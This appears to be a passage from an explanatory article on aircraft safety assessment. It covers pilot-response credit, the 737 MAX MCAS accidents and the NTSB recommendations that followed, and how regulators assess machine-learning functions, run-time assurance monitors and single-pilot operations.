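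The FAA rejected another suggestion from Transport Canada, which wanted to define a major failure condition partly by whether the pilot needed considerable effort to keep control, and a hazardous one by whether the pilot needed intense effort. The FAA replied that its definitions already covered workload and that changing them would make them differ from EASA's. The Canadian wording would have made engineers state how hard the pilot had to work to keep a failure in its class, which is easy to overlook when the assessment records only "major".

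### Where authority enters

The division of authority affects this assessment in two places. The first is actuator authority, which limits how far a fault can move the aircraft. If a function's motor can move a surface by only one degree, a software error in that function cannot move it by five. Speed matters as well:

movement before the pilot responds = speed of the surface × response time

An error that grows by a quarter of a degree per second reaches half a degree if the pilot responds after two seconds, and a full degree if the pilot responds after four. The FAA's principles of fail-safe design include built-in limits on the effect of a failure.

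The second is *pilot credit*, the assumption that the crew will notice a failure and counter it in time. A runaway nose-down movement would destroy the aircraft if nobody intervened. If the crew will certainly stop it within a few seconds, engineers can class it as major, because it only adds to the crew's workload. Pilot credit depends on change authority, because a crew cannot counter a function they cannot stop or overpower.

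In the United States, the FAA's revised section 25.933 gives manufacturers two ways to show that thrust reversers are safe. These devices direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A manufacturer can show that the aircraft would remain controllable if a reverser opened in flight, or it can assume that the aircraft would be lost and show that such an opening is extremely improbable. The safety argument depends less on preventing the failure when the pilot is better able to cope with it.

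The FAA allows pilot credit only if the manufacturer verifies that the aircraft gives the indication, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks. Pilot credit should not replace good design.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If pilots can recognise the failure and the response doesn't overload them, the analysis can treat the response as successful, which makes the crew's failure rate zero in the calculation. There is no intermediate category for a response that usually works, so if the crew can't manage the response, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

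### A worked example

Suppose a function that trims the nose down malfunctions once in 100,000 flight hours, and that the aircraft crashes unless the pilot counters the fault. The crash rate is then

fault rate × chance that the pilot fails to counter the fault

To meet the limit of one in a billion, the pilot can fail at most once in 10,000 faults:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody has measured human performance nearly this precisely. All 20 pilots in the surprise stall experiment recovered, but this shows only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would require about 30,000 surprised pilots to recover without a single failure.

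If the pilot instead fails once in ten faults, the crash rate is one per million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, this function would cause about three crashes a year, compared with one about every 330 years at the limit.

A designer can close the gap in several ways.

| Design | Faults per flight hour | Chance that a monitor misses the fault | Chance that the pilot fails | Result |
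|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 100,000 | No monitor | 1 in 10 | 1 crash in 1 million hours: too high |
| Less actuator authority | 1 in 100,000 | No monitor | Not needed to prevent a crash | Major at worst: meets the limit for that class |
| Independent monitor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 crash in 1 billion hours: meets the limit |
| More reliable function | 1 in 100 million | No monitor | 1 in 10 | 1 crash in 1 billion hours: meets the limit |

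Reducing actuator authority is the most robust of these remedies because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault. The limit has to cover everything the function can do before someone stops it:

number of activations × movement per activation ≤ movement the pilot can offset

Suppose the pilot can hold the nose up with the elevators against four degrees of nose-down stabiliser. A function that can move the stabiliser by one degree, only once, leaves a margin of three degrees. If it can repeat the movement, the fifth activation takes the stabiliser beyond what the elevators can offset, unless the pilot trims it back in between. However, limiting the function's authority may leave it too weak to do its job, such as preventing a stall.

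An independent monitor compares what the function is doing with other data and disconnects it when something is wrong. If the assessment takes no credit for the pilot, the monitor in this example could miss at most one fault in 10,000. The FAA's guidance on latent failures contains the same calculation. If the remaining component fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that its partner has already failed unnoticed can be at most 1 in 10,000. A monitor that fails once in 100,000 hours would therefore have to be tested every ten hours. A monitor will also sometimes disconnect a healthy function, so the aircraft must be safe without that function.

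Making the function 1,000 times as reliable usually means adding a second channel, because better parts alone are seldom enough. As with backup sensors, the benefit depends on how often one fault affects both. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the function acts only when they agree, its failure rate can fall to once in 100 million hours only if no more than about one channel failure in 1,000 affects both.

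The pilot's failure rate of one in ten is only illustrative, and a manufacturer could not use it in a certification analysis under the FAA's approach. The example shows how much an analysis can understate risk when it treats a plausible but unreliable pilot response as certain.

### When one sensor misleads both the function and the pilot

Multiplying the fault rate by the pilot's failure rate assumes that the fault doesn't affect the pilot's ability to respond. A false sensor reading can violate this assumption by both triggering the function and corrupting the instruments the pilot would use to diagnose the fault.

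Suppose that nine-tenths of the function's faults are internal, with clear instruments, and that pilots fail to counter only 1 in 10,000 of them. The other tenth come from a sensor that also feeds the displays and the stall warning, and pilots fail in one of five of those cases. The overall chance of failure is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.02

This is 1 in 50, or 200 times the limit in the worked example. Almost all the risk comes from the shared sensor. Even a perfect pilot response to internal faults would barely change the result.

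The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it names sensors that supply several systems as a possible common cause. It asks manufacturers to look for causes that could disable both a system and its safeguard. If the assessment relies on a pilot to stop a fault, that pilot is a safeguard, so the analysis should include anything that could mislead them. On the Qantas flight, for example, the faulty data unit affected both the computers and the crew's warnings.

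### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) combined high actuator authority, a shared sensor and generous credit for pilot response. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found that the 737 MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and had redesigned housings, tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack and medium speeds. Boeing countered this partly with MCAS, which automatically trimmed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser.

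In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. According to published accounts, one activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees in the first version and 2.5 degrees in the version that entered service. Boeing then reassessed the hazards with pilots in a motion simulator and left their severity class unchanged.

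As delivered, MCAS operated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It acted if the angle of attack from either of two sensors passed a threshold, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The limit on each activation therefore did not limit the total, and two activations of 2.5 degrees that the pilots did not counter would add up to 5 degrees, and three to 7.5.

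Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. This class carried a limit of about one in 100,000 hours and no ban on single failures, which left room for a design that relied on one sensor at a time. According to the NTSB, the class rested on a timely response from the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would:

- readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the control column;
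- counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength;
- immediately trim away the extra force; and
- treat a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim.

Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The test crews felt the column force and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger this movement, so the crews got none of the other warnings that the reading would cause. In effect, Boeing measured how pilots respond to a fault inside the system when their instruments show no other problem.

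Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, not only for MCAS, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. In one guide on flight testing, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to remove unusual control forces, so the forces would not last "for any significant duration".

### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The left *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose rose and continued for the whole flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were also wrong. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was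 trimming by itself. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew flew to their destination using the manual trim wheel.

A different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next day, with the same false reading. The first officer had to ask a controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed. MCAS activated after the flaps came up, stopped when the crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, and resumed when the flaps were retracted. It then trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew used the trim switches to counter each movement, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

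Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The stick shaker started, and once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly countered this movement and fully countered the next one. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the recorder data are consistent with the crew having used them. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, two brief electric trim inputs indicated that the electric trim had power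 again. Five seconds later, MCAS activated and the nose went down. All 157 people on board died.

The NTSB drew this account from preliminary accident reports, but the recorder data are clear enough to test the assumptions. None of the three crews performed the runaway stabiliser procedure at the first movement. The first crew eventually found the remedy after several activations, so the assessment had some basis for counting on pilots to respond. The Ethiopian crew apparently found it sooner, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The repeated activations may have made the diagnosis harder, because the movement stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and so did not look continuous.

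Three flights are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they can show that a very low rate is implausible. If crews failed to counter this fault only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least two of three independent crews would fail would be about 3 in 100 million. More training might have improved the crews' chances, but the assessment had relied on pilots with the training they actually had.

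### The NTSB's recommendations and the redesign

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA that addressed the assessment method more than the crews' mistakes. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess every 737 MAX failure for which the company had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts they might face at once. Where pilots might respond differently, the NTSB wanted Boeing to change the design, the procedures or the training. It wanted the same from the manufacturers of all other American airliners, and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

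It also recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules and guidance. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. The last two recommendations were that the FAA set design standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts sound together, and then require those systems on airliners.

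By then Boeing had developed new software for MCAS, and the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020. The redesigned function compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ significantly. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and its total movement is small enough that the pilots can control pitch with the column alone.

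The sensor comparison works as a monitor, and the other two changes reduce actuator authority. Together they make the safety argument depend much less on the crew diagnosing the failure quickly, because pilots who don't understand what has happened can still hold the nose up by pulling back. However, with two sensors the computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right, so it has to switch MCAS off and the pilots must fly without it.

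### What the rules now require of pilot-response assumptions

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to the FAA, Section 115, which covers system safety assessments, requires an emphasis on clear documentation of technical details, failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them. This is useful because a reviewer can challenge a written response time more easily than an unstated belief that the pilot will cope.

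The FAA issued its revised guidance on section 25.1309 in August 2024, partly to carry out that instruction. A manufacturer that relies on a crew response should now consult pilots and human factors specialists about that response, draw on in-service experience, and work out what happens if the crew responds late, wrongly or not at all. In complex situations it may need to confirm the specialists' view in a simulator or in flight. If a late response would have severe effects, the failure may count as an unsafe operating condition, and section 25.1309 requires that the crew get timely information about such conditions. Any warning that calls for immediate action should come while the aircraft and the pilots can still prevent a catastrophe.

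Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider how complex the situation is, what information the crew has, and how other failures might affect the crew's performance. An assessment of MCAS that followed this guidance would have had to address the stick shaker and the conflicting airspeeds. It would probably also have exposed the risk of repeated activation, since responding late to MCAS was much more dangerous than responding promptly.

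The guidance is still weaker than the NTSB's recommendations in some respects. It is one acceptable way to comply with the rule, and a manufacturer may propose another. It sets no standard response time and keeps the all-or-nothing treatment of pilot credit. A panel of specialists who already know the failure may also recognise it more easily than a crew who don't. The review is therefore more convincing when the manufacturer tests the whole failure, with all its alerts, on pilots who don't expect it.

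The new rule applies mainly to new designs, and to existing ones when a manufacturer changes them significantly. It does not change section 25.672, which covers stability systems such as MCAS. That section allows a manufacturer to rely on pilots to initially counter a failure by moving the controls "in the normal sense", and Boeing based one of its assumptions on this provision. The FAA said in 2024 that it was still discussing guidance on section 25.672 with other regulators, and that its work on section 115 was continuing.

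Industry has begun to develop its own methods. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the 737 MAX accidents and made 15 more. Its main topics included assumptions about the crew and pilot response time. GAMA (2024) then published a method for predicting crew errors, in which engineers write down their assumptions, analyse each task and identify the mistakes that pilots could make. This can help a designer find and remove a likely mistake before the first flight, but it does not supply the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that the worked example would need.

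## What changes when the automated function is machine learning

MCAS did what its designers had specified on all three flights. A function built with machine learning can go wrong in another way, by producing the wrong output for a particular input even when the sensors are accurate, the computers are working and the code has no mistakes. The safety assessment has to predict how often this will happen.

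### Why a learned function has an error rate

EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper that conventional software has no failure probability of its own. The failure probability calculated for a digital function reflects only the reliability of its inputs and of the hardware that runs it. Regulators rely on a recognised development process to make harmful errors in the program unlikely.

DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, depends on tracing each line of code back to a requirement. A neural network that finds a runway in a camera image has no line of code that defines a runway. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. DO-178 is therefore insufficient for such systems, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

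A trained network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it receives the same image. Its errors still have to be described statistically, because it almost never receives the same image twice. Developers can test it on only a sample of the images it might receive, so they measure how often it is wrong on that sample and infer how often it will be wrong in service.

The error rate depends on the conditions as well as the network. Suppose a network misplaces the runway in 1 of 100,000 images in ordinary light, but in 1 of 100 when a low sun shines on wet concrete. If low sun on wet concrete accounts for 1 per cent of images, the overall error rate is about 1 in 9,000. At an airport where it accounts for 20 per cent, the rate is about 1 in 500, which is 18 times higher, even though the software is the same and nothing has broken.

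### Staying inside the operational domain

EASA requires developers to declare the system's operational domain, the conditions in which it should work. A more detailed description, the operational design domain, covers the conditions for the learned component. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats these descriptions as a "proxy" for traceability. Because developers can't point to the rule that produced an output, they can instead show that the input fell within the declared conditions.

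They also have to plan for inputs outside the domain, which can occur when sensors fail or airports change their lighting and markings. EASA expects some combination of three measures: detecting such inputs, continuing to deliver the intended behaviour by other means, and keeping the aircraft safe when the function can no longer perform its task.

Detecting input unlike the training data is fairly simple when the input is a few numbers, such as speed and temperature, because a program can compare each with a permitted range. It is much harder for images, because every pixel may have an ordinary brightness while the whole picture resembles nothing in the training data. EASA suggests a separate detector that estimates whether an image belongs to the same population as the training images, but this detector can also be wrong.

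Issue 02 applies these ideas to a visual landing guidance system from Daedalean, a developer of machine learning for aircraft. The system finds the runway's corners in camera images and calculates the aircraft's position from them. It also estimates its own uncertainty and disables its guidance if that uncertainty is high or the image looks unfamiliar.

Disabling the output is reasonable when the system only advises. It works less well when the system has been flying the aircraft, because the pilot gets the task back in unusual conditions and perhaps without warning. In the surprise stall experiment, most pilots' first action was wrong after a much simpler change. A learned function with authority therefore needs a backup that can continue the task while the pilot works out what has happened.

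### From test results to a failure probability

Issue 02 adds several steps to the ordinary safety assessment. The developer lists the ways the learned component can fail and how the system would detect each failure. The runway network, for example, might miss a runway, report one that isn't there, or place a real one too far to the left. The developer then chooses performance metrics that measure these failures. A general accuracy score may not do this, because it could count an error of one pixel the same as an error of half a runway.

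The next step is to estimate errors on data the network has never met. A network usually performs better on its training data, and the difference is the *generalisation gap*:

expected error in service = error on the training data + generalisation gap

Developers can estimate an upper bound for the gap from the complexity of the model or from its performance on separate data. They then check the bound against test data not used in development. In the Daedalean example, independent groups created the training and test sets, and the developers had no access to the test set while building the network.

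Suppose the network is wrong on 20 of a million training images, and the upper bound on the gap is another 30 per million. The expected error rate is then at most 50 per million, or 1 in 20,000 images. At ten images a second, the network would make at most 1.8 expected errors per hour of use.

A single misread image may do no harm, because conventional software after the network can ignore a runway position that jumps sideways for a tenth of a second. Suppose an error is dangerous only if it lasts a full second, or ten images. Ten errors in a row would practically never happen if errors were independent, but successive images look almost the same, so whatever caused one error will probably cause another. If one misread image in 100 begins a run that lasts a full second, a dangerous error occurs about once in 56 hours, while the limit for a major failure condition is once in 100,000 hours.

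The developer therefore has to measure how errors cluster. Daedalean's requirements limit the errors over sequences of images. Duplicating the network raises a similar problem, since two networks trained on similar data may fail on the same images. EASA asks developers to check that supposedly independent components have uncorrelated errors.

The equation also gives an average over the whole domain, which can be low even when errors are dangerously high in some conditions, such as low sun on wet concrete. EASA therefore asks developers to look for regions where errors are high and to add limitations or other protection there. Some uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, which more data can fill. Random sensor noise and labeling mistakes will remain to some extent, so the assessment has to allow for their effects conservatively.

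EASA acknowledges that linking probabilities from machine learning to a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. The procedure gives an inspector specific claims to challenge, such as the bound on the gap or the independence of errors. But a failure rate derived from a test score is still less well established than that of a hydraulic pump.

The assessment continues after the aircraft enters service. Developers have to decide in advance which data to record and what results would show that the original assumptions no longer hold, for example because the images have gradually changed. The recorded data could reveal a growing error rate before it causes an accident, but only if they also show what the correct output would have been.

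### The exclusion of the two highest assurance levels

EASA addresses the remaining uncertainty by limiting how critical the learned components can be. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept only applications in which those components contain nothing at assurance levels A or B, the two highest. EASA says it set this limit because it has little operational experience with the guidance and lacks accepted methods for showing compliance with some of the most demanding objectives. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

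It is unclear whether Proposed Issue 03 keeps this exclusion. EASA did not mention it when announcing the document in June 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports "strict criticality limits" on off-the-shelf models, including the large language models behind chatbots, so some limits evidently remain, but the paper does not specify whether levels A and B are still closed to learned components in general. Until EASA settles the final text, a developer would be unwise to assume that those levels are open.

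EASA's exclusion protects people only if the severity class is right, and that class may depend on assuming that the pilots will respond correctly. Because Boeing relied on the pilots, it classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which usually calls for assurance level C. For that failure condition, EASA's exclusion would not have ruled out a learned version of MCAS. The revised American guidance on crew response is therefore as important for learned functions as the exclusion itself.

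### What partial authority adds to the evidence

When a pilot approves every decision, a wrong output from the model does harm only if the pilot accepts it. Under partial authority, some outputs take effect before anyone checks them, so the pilot has to notice any wrong ones and reverse them in time.

Suppose a virtual co-pilot makes one seriously wrong decision in 1,000 flights. If a pilot must approve each decision and misses one error in ten, a wrong decision takes effect once in 10,000 flights. If the co-pilot can act without approval and the pilot notices only half the errors in time, one goes uncorrected every 2,000 flights, which is five times as often with the same model.

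*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, also places the critical threshold between Levels 2A and 2B. Pilots now train to take over when automation fails, but a system that takes the initiative and negotiates with them shares control less predictably. Its calculations may also be too complex for pilots to follow without an added explanation, however much classroom training they receive.

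The same paper sets out 165 design requirements and reports their use on three prototypes. One helps a single pilot recover from startle by pointing out the instruments that matter, and another helps a crew choose a new destination. In both, the pilots remain in charge. Only the third, an assistant for controllers in an airport tower, can act unless a person vetoes it. The trials indicate that design teams find the requirements usable, but provide little evidence about partial authority in a cockpit.

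A safety case for partial authority needs evidence on at least three points that approval would otherwise largely cover.

**The pilot can follow what the system is doing.** Daedalean's display shows an enlarged picture of the runway corners that the network has found. A pilot can see at a glance whether the corners are in the right place, and if they are, the guidance should be accurate. A decision to divert can't be shown this simply, because it combines weather, fuel, runway length and other factors. To test whether pilots can follow such decisions, developers could stop a simulation at random moments and ask them what the system will do next, since pilots who often guess wrong can't properly supervise it.

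At Level 2B the system can change the division of work during the flight. If it can take over the radio, the navigation and the landing gear separately, there are many chances for confusion about who has each task. A useful trial would interrupt pilots during these changes and count the tasks that neither the pilot nor the system performed and the tasks that both attempted.

**The pilot can still undo an error after noticing it.** For each decision the system may take alone, the developer needs to establish the last moment when a correction would work and show that pilots normally notice the error before then. If there is no such moment, the system should request the pilot's approval before acting.

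A very accurate model can make the pilot's part harder, because it is difficult to keep checking a system that is almost always right. If the model makes one serious error in 1,000 flights, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would meet one about every two years. EASA distinguishes acceptable reliance from overreliance by whether the user can still oversee the system, and asks developers to ensure that there is no risk of overreliance. No developer could prove that. A more realistic standard would be to measure how often pilots miss planted errors after many uneventful hours.

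### Run-time assurance and Boeing's auto-taxi system

Designers can also limit the harm from a wrong output without relying on anyone to notice it. In *run-time assurance*, a simple monitor checks the commands of a complex function while the aircraft is operating. Engineers can verify the monitor by conventional methods, even if they cannot fully verify the complex function. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes the arrangement. If a command would keep the aircraft within safe bounds, a switch lets it through; otherwise, the switch disconnects the complex function and connects a backup. Auto-GCAS works in much the same way, with a human pilot in place of the complex function.

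One example is Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, which detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Boeing plans to add cameras to identify the obstacles. The system can stop for an obstacle, follow it or go around it. One of the two pilots watches the system instead of steering. The pilots keep what Boeing calls "ultimate authority" over the aircraft's movement and are responsible for deciding whether conditions are suitable and for keeping the airport map current.

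The run-time monitor in this example is hypothetical because Boeing's use case does not describe one, and the braking figures are hypothetical too. The aircraft is taxiing at 20 knots when a learned planner commands a left turn at the same speed.

1. The monitor receives the command, together with the aircraft's speed and position, the route that the crew confirmed and the lidar distances.
2. It finds that the turn is on the confirmed route. It then compares the speed with the airport limit for turns, which Boeing gives as 10 knots, and rejects the command.
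3. The switch disconnects the planner and connects the backup, which keeps the aircraft on the centre line and brakes to a stop.
4. An alert informs the crew. The planner stays disconnected until a pilot reconnects it.

At 20 knots the aircraft covers 34 feet a second. If it brakes at 5 feet per second squared, it needs about 114 feet to stop, plus the 17 feet it travels during half a second of processing. The monitor therefore has to act while at least 131 feet ahead are clear. On a slippery surface with half the braking, the distance is about 245 feet, so a monitor calibrated for dry concrete would switch far too late.

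A more serious weakness is that the monitor can enforce only the limits its designers wrote down. Suppose the speech recogniser mishears an instruction to stop before a runway as permission to cross it. The planner then commands a slow, smooth crossing with no obstacle in sight. Speed, distance and braking are all within bounds, so the monitor allows the command.

Boeing's design has some protection against this. The aircraft stops at holding points unless it has clearance to continue, and the crew confirms the route before the aircraft moves. But ground control can change the clearance during the taxi, and the system then adjusts the route and reads the change back. The crew monitors this in the use case, but it isn't clear whether they must approve the new route before the aircraft follows it. A monitor could require the pilots to press a button before every runway crossing. The pilots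 would then again approve the decision where an error could be worst, and the system could handle the rest.

The monitor also fails if it relies on the same faulty information as the planner. If the lidar does not detect a dark tow bar, both will treat the way ahead as clear. The backup must also be safe wherever it takes over. Stopping is usually a good response on a taxiway, but not halfway across an active runway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup must be able to fly it, perhaps until it lands.

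Boeing looked for hazards of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats the crew, the controllers and the software as a set of control loops. Analysts ask when each command would be dangerous, even if no part has failed. This suits learned functions well, because a clearance can be misheard when every component is working. The method identifies hazards but does not give their probability.

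If the learned function issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000, an unsafe command reaches the controls once in 10 million hours, which would meet the limit for a hazardous failure condition. Conventional practice might also let designers develop the learned function to a lower assurance level because an independent monitor protects against its errors. However, Issue 02 forbids lowering the level for items within a learned component. It is less clear whether EASA would let a separate conventional monitor lower the level of the whole component. This will largely determine whether run-time assurance can bring machine learning into more critical functions.

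### What a second pilot does during the cruise

A second pilot checks judgement as well as the speeds and distances that a monitor can check. An EASA research project examined what would be lost if one pilot flew the cruise alone while the other slept. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed this for long flights, where it could reduce the number of pilots on board. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

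In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined interviews, a large survey, earlier research and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators to assess flights in which one pilot is alone in the cockpit while the other rests. The pilot was alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up and be briefed. They concluded that these flights could not currently be shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots in the cockpit.

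Cross-checking was one of the main problems. In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The pilots noticed the mistake only when the other one returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has entered an altitude correctly, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could check every decision.

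Another problem was detecting that the pilot was unwell. In an earlier simulation, fellow pilots took 90 seconds on average to recognise incapacitation. A person in the next seat can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd remark, and can ask a question. Cameras and heart-rate sensors were not yet accurate enough to match a human observer, especially when the pilot was only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for illogical inputs would be slow to detect a problem in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for a long time.

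The sleeping pilot could not take over immediately either. Earlier studies found that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, the woken pilot had to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, and most crews found this rule difficult to follow. The experiments found no effect of grogginess on how well crews handled an engine fire, but the resting pilot had already been awake for a few minutes when the fire began. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again. Toilet breaks were also an obstacle, because healthy pilots need one after a little more than two hours on average and a pilot flying alone cannot leave the seat.

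EASA accepted the conclusion, but only for current cockpits and "within the limits of the research". Those limits were considerable, since at least one experiment had few participants and manufacturers did not give the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. The project therefore failed to show that the concept was safe enough, but it did not rule out that a future cockpit could make it so. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the result was unsurprising because EASA had already said in January that cockpits would have to change first.

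The project did not test a virtual co-pilot based on machine learning, but it lists what one would have to replace. Replacing it is easiest during cruise, whereas Proxima, EASA's hypothetical co-pilot, would have to do so during an approach, with no resting pilot to call. EASA now wants new monitoring and workload systems proven beneficial in cockpits with two pilots first. This order is sensible because the second pilot can catch a new system's mistakes while engineers find out how often it makes them.

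### Credit for accidents prevented

Certifiers have traditionally assessed what happens when a function fails, without giving credit for the accidents it prevents. Proposed Issue 03 would change this for AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a developer who shows a *net safety benefit* could receive a one-level reduction in the required assurance level. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum level.

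The credit would matter most for a function at level B. If EASA still excludes levels A and B but applies the exclusion after the reduction, it could accept the function at level C when it would otherwise refuse it.

The principle is sound, since a strict standard can lead to deaths if it keeps a useful system out of the cockpit. Regulators already applied similar reasoning to the reliability of Garmin's Autoland. But the benefit is hard to measure. Suppose a function would prevent five accidents in 10 million flight hours and cause one. If less rigorous development doubled the accidents it caused, it would still prevent three more than it caused. But if the developer had overestimated the benefit and the function prevented only 1.5 accidents over the same hours, it would make flying more dangerous.

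Neither number is easy to obtain. Airbus's figure for loss-of-control accidents does not isolate the effect of envelope protection, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many more errors remain after development at level C than at level B. The benefit also depends on who uses the function, as the case of the two healthy pilots who left Autoland on over Colorado shows. Any credit should therefore apply only to the use for which the developer demonstrated the benefit.

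On present evidence, the case for credit is strongest for functions that act when a crash is otherwise almost certain. It is much weaker for a virtual co-pilot that shares routine work, because it is compared with a human crew that already performs very well.

Proposed Issue 03 would also let developers collect evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system runs during real flights without controlling anything. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 300,000 hours in a year. If there were no failures in that time, a developer could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure condition. Reaching the same confidence for the hazardous limit would take the same fleet a century. Because the system takes no action in shadow operations, they can't show how pilots would respond to it, which makes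 them better evidence about the model than about partial authority.

### The American approach and the first certificates

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's six levels. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance treats AI as a tool for which people and organisations remain responsible, and warns against describing it as if it were a person. The roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses, work within existing safety requirements where it can, and use industry standards.

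This approach has an advantage over the European scheme, because a developer gains nothing by arguing over whether a system "cooperates" or "collaborates". But it gives less guidance on what a pilot must be able to do when a learned function acts without approval. EASA identifies the change to acting without approval and attaches additional human-factors objectives to it. For a fixed model, both approaches still require showing that its errors are rare enough given the harm they could do.

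European certification has so far concentrated on functions that inform or warn. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that the first applications might be a runway overrun warning system, followed by a traffic detection system, within 12 months. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuing safety assessment once in service.

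Both were forecasts, and EASA's later accounts do not confirm them. In September 2026, EASA described assistance to aircrew as one of the uses that aviation was exploring, and its list of recent achievements contained guidance, a draft rule and research but no certified cockpit system. AVweb reported demonstrations that month but also mentioned no certificate. The public evidence therefore does not establish that EASA had certified any machine learning function for an airliner cockpit by then.

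Both candidates would probably be at Level 1, because they would give the pilot information or a warning and leave every decision to the crew. Certifying one would test EASA's methods for measuring a model's errors, but not EASA's methods for partial authority.
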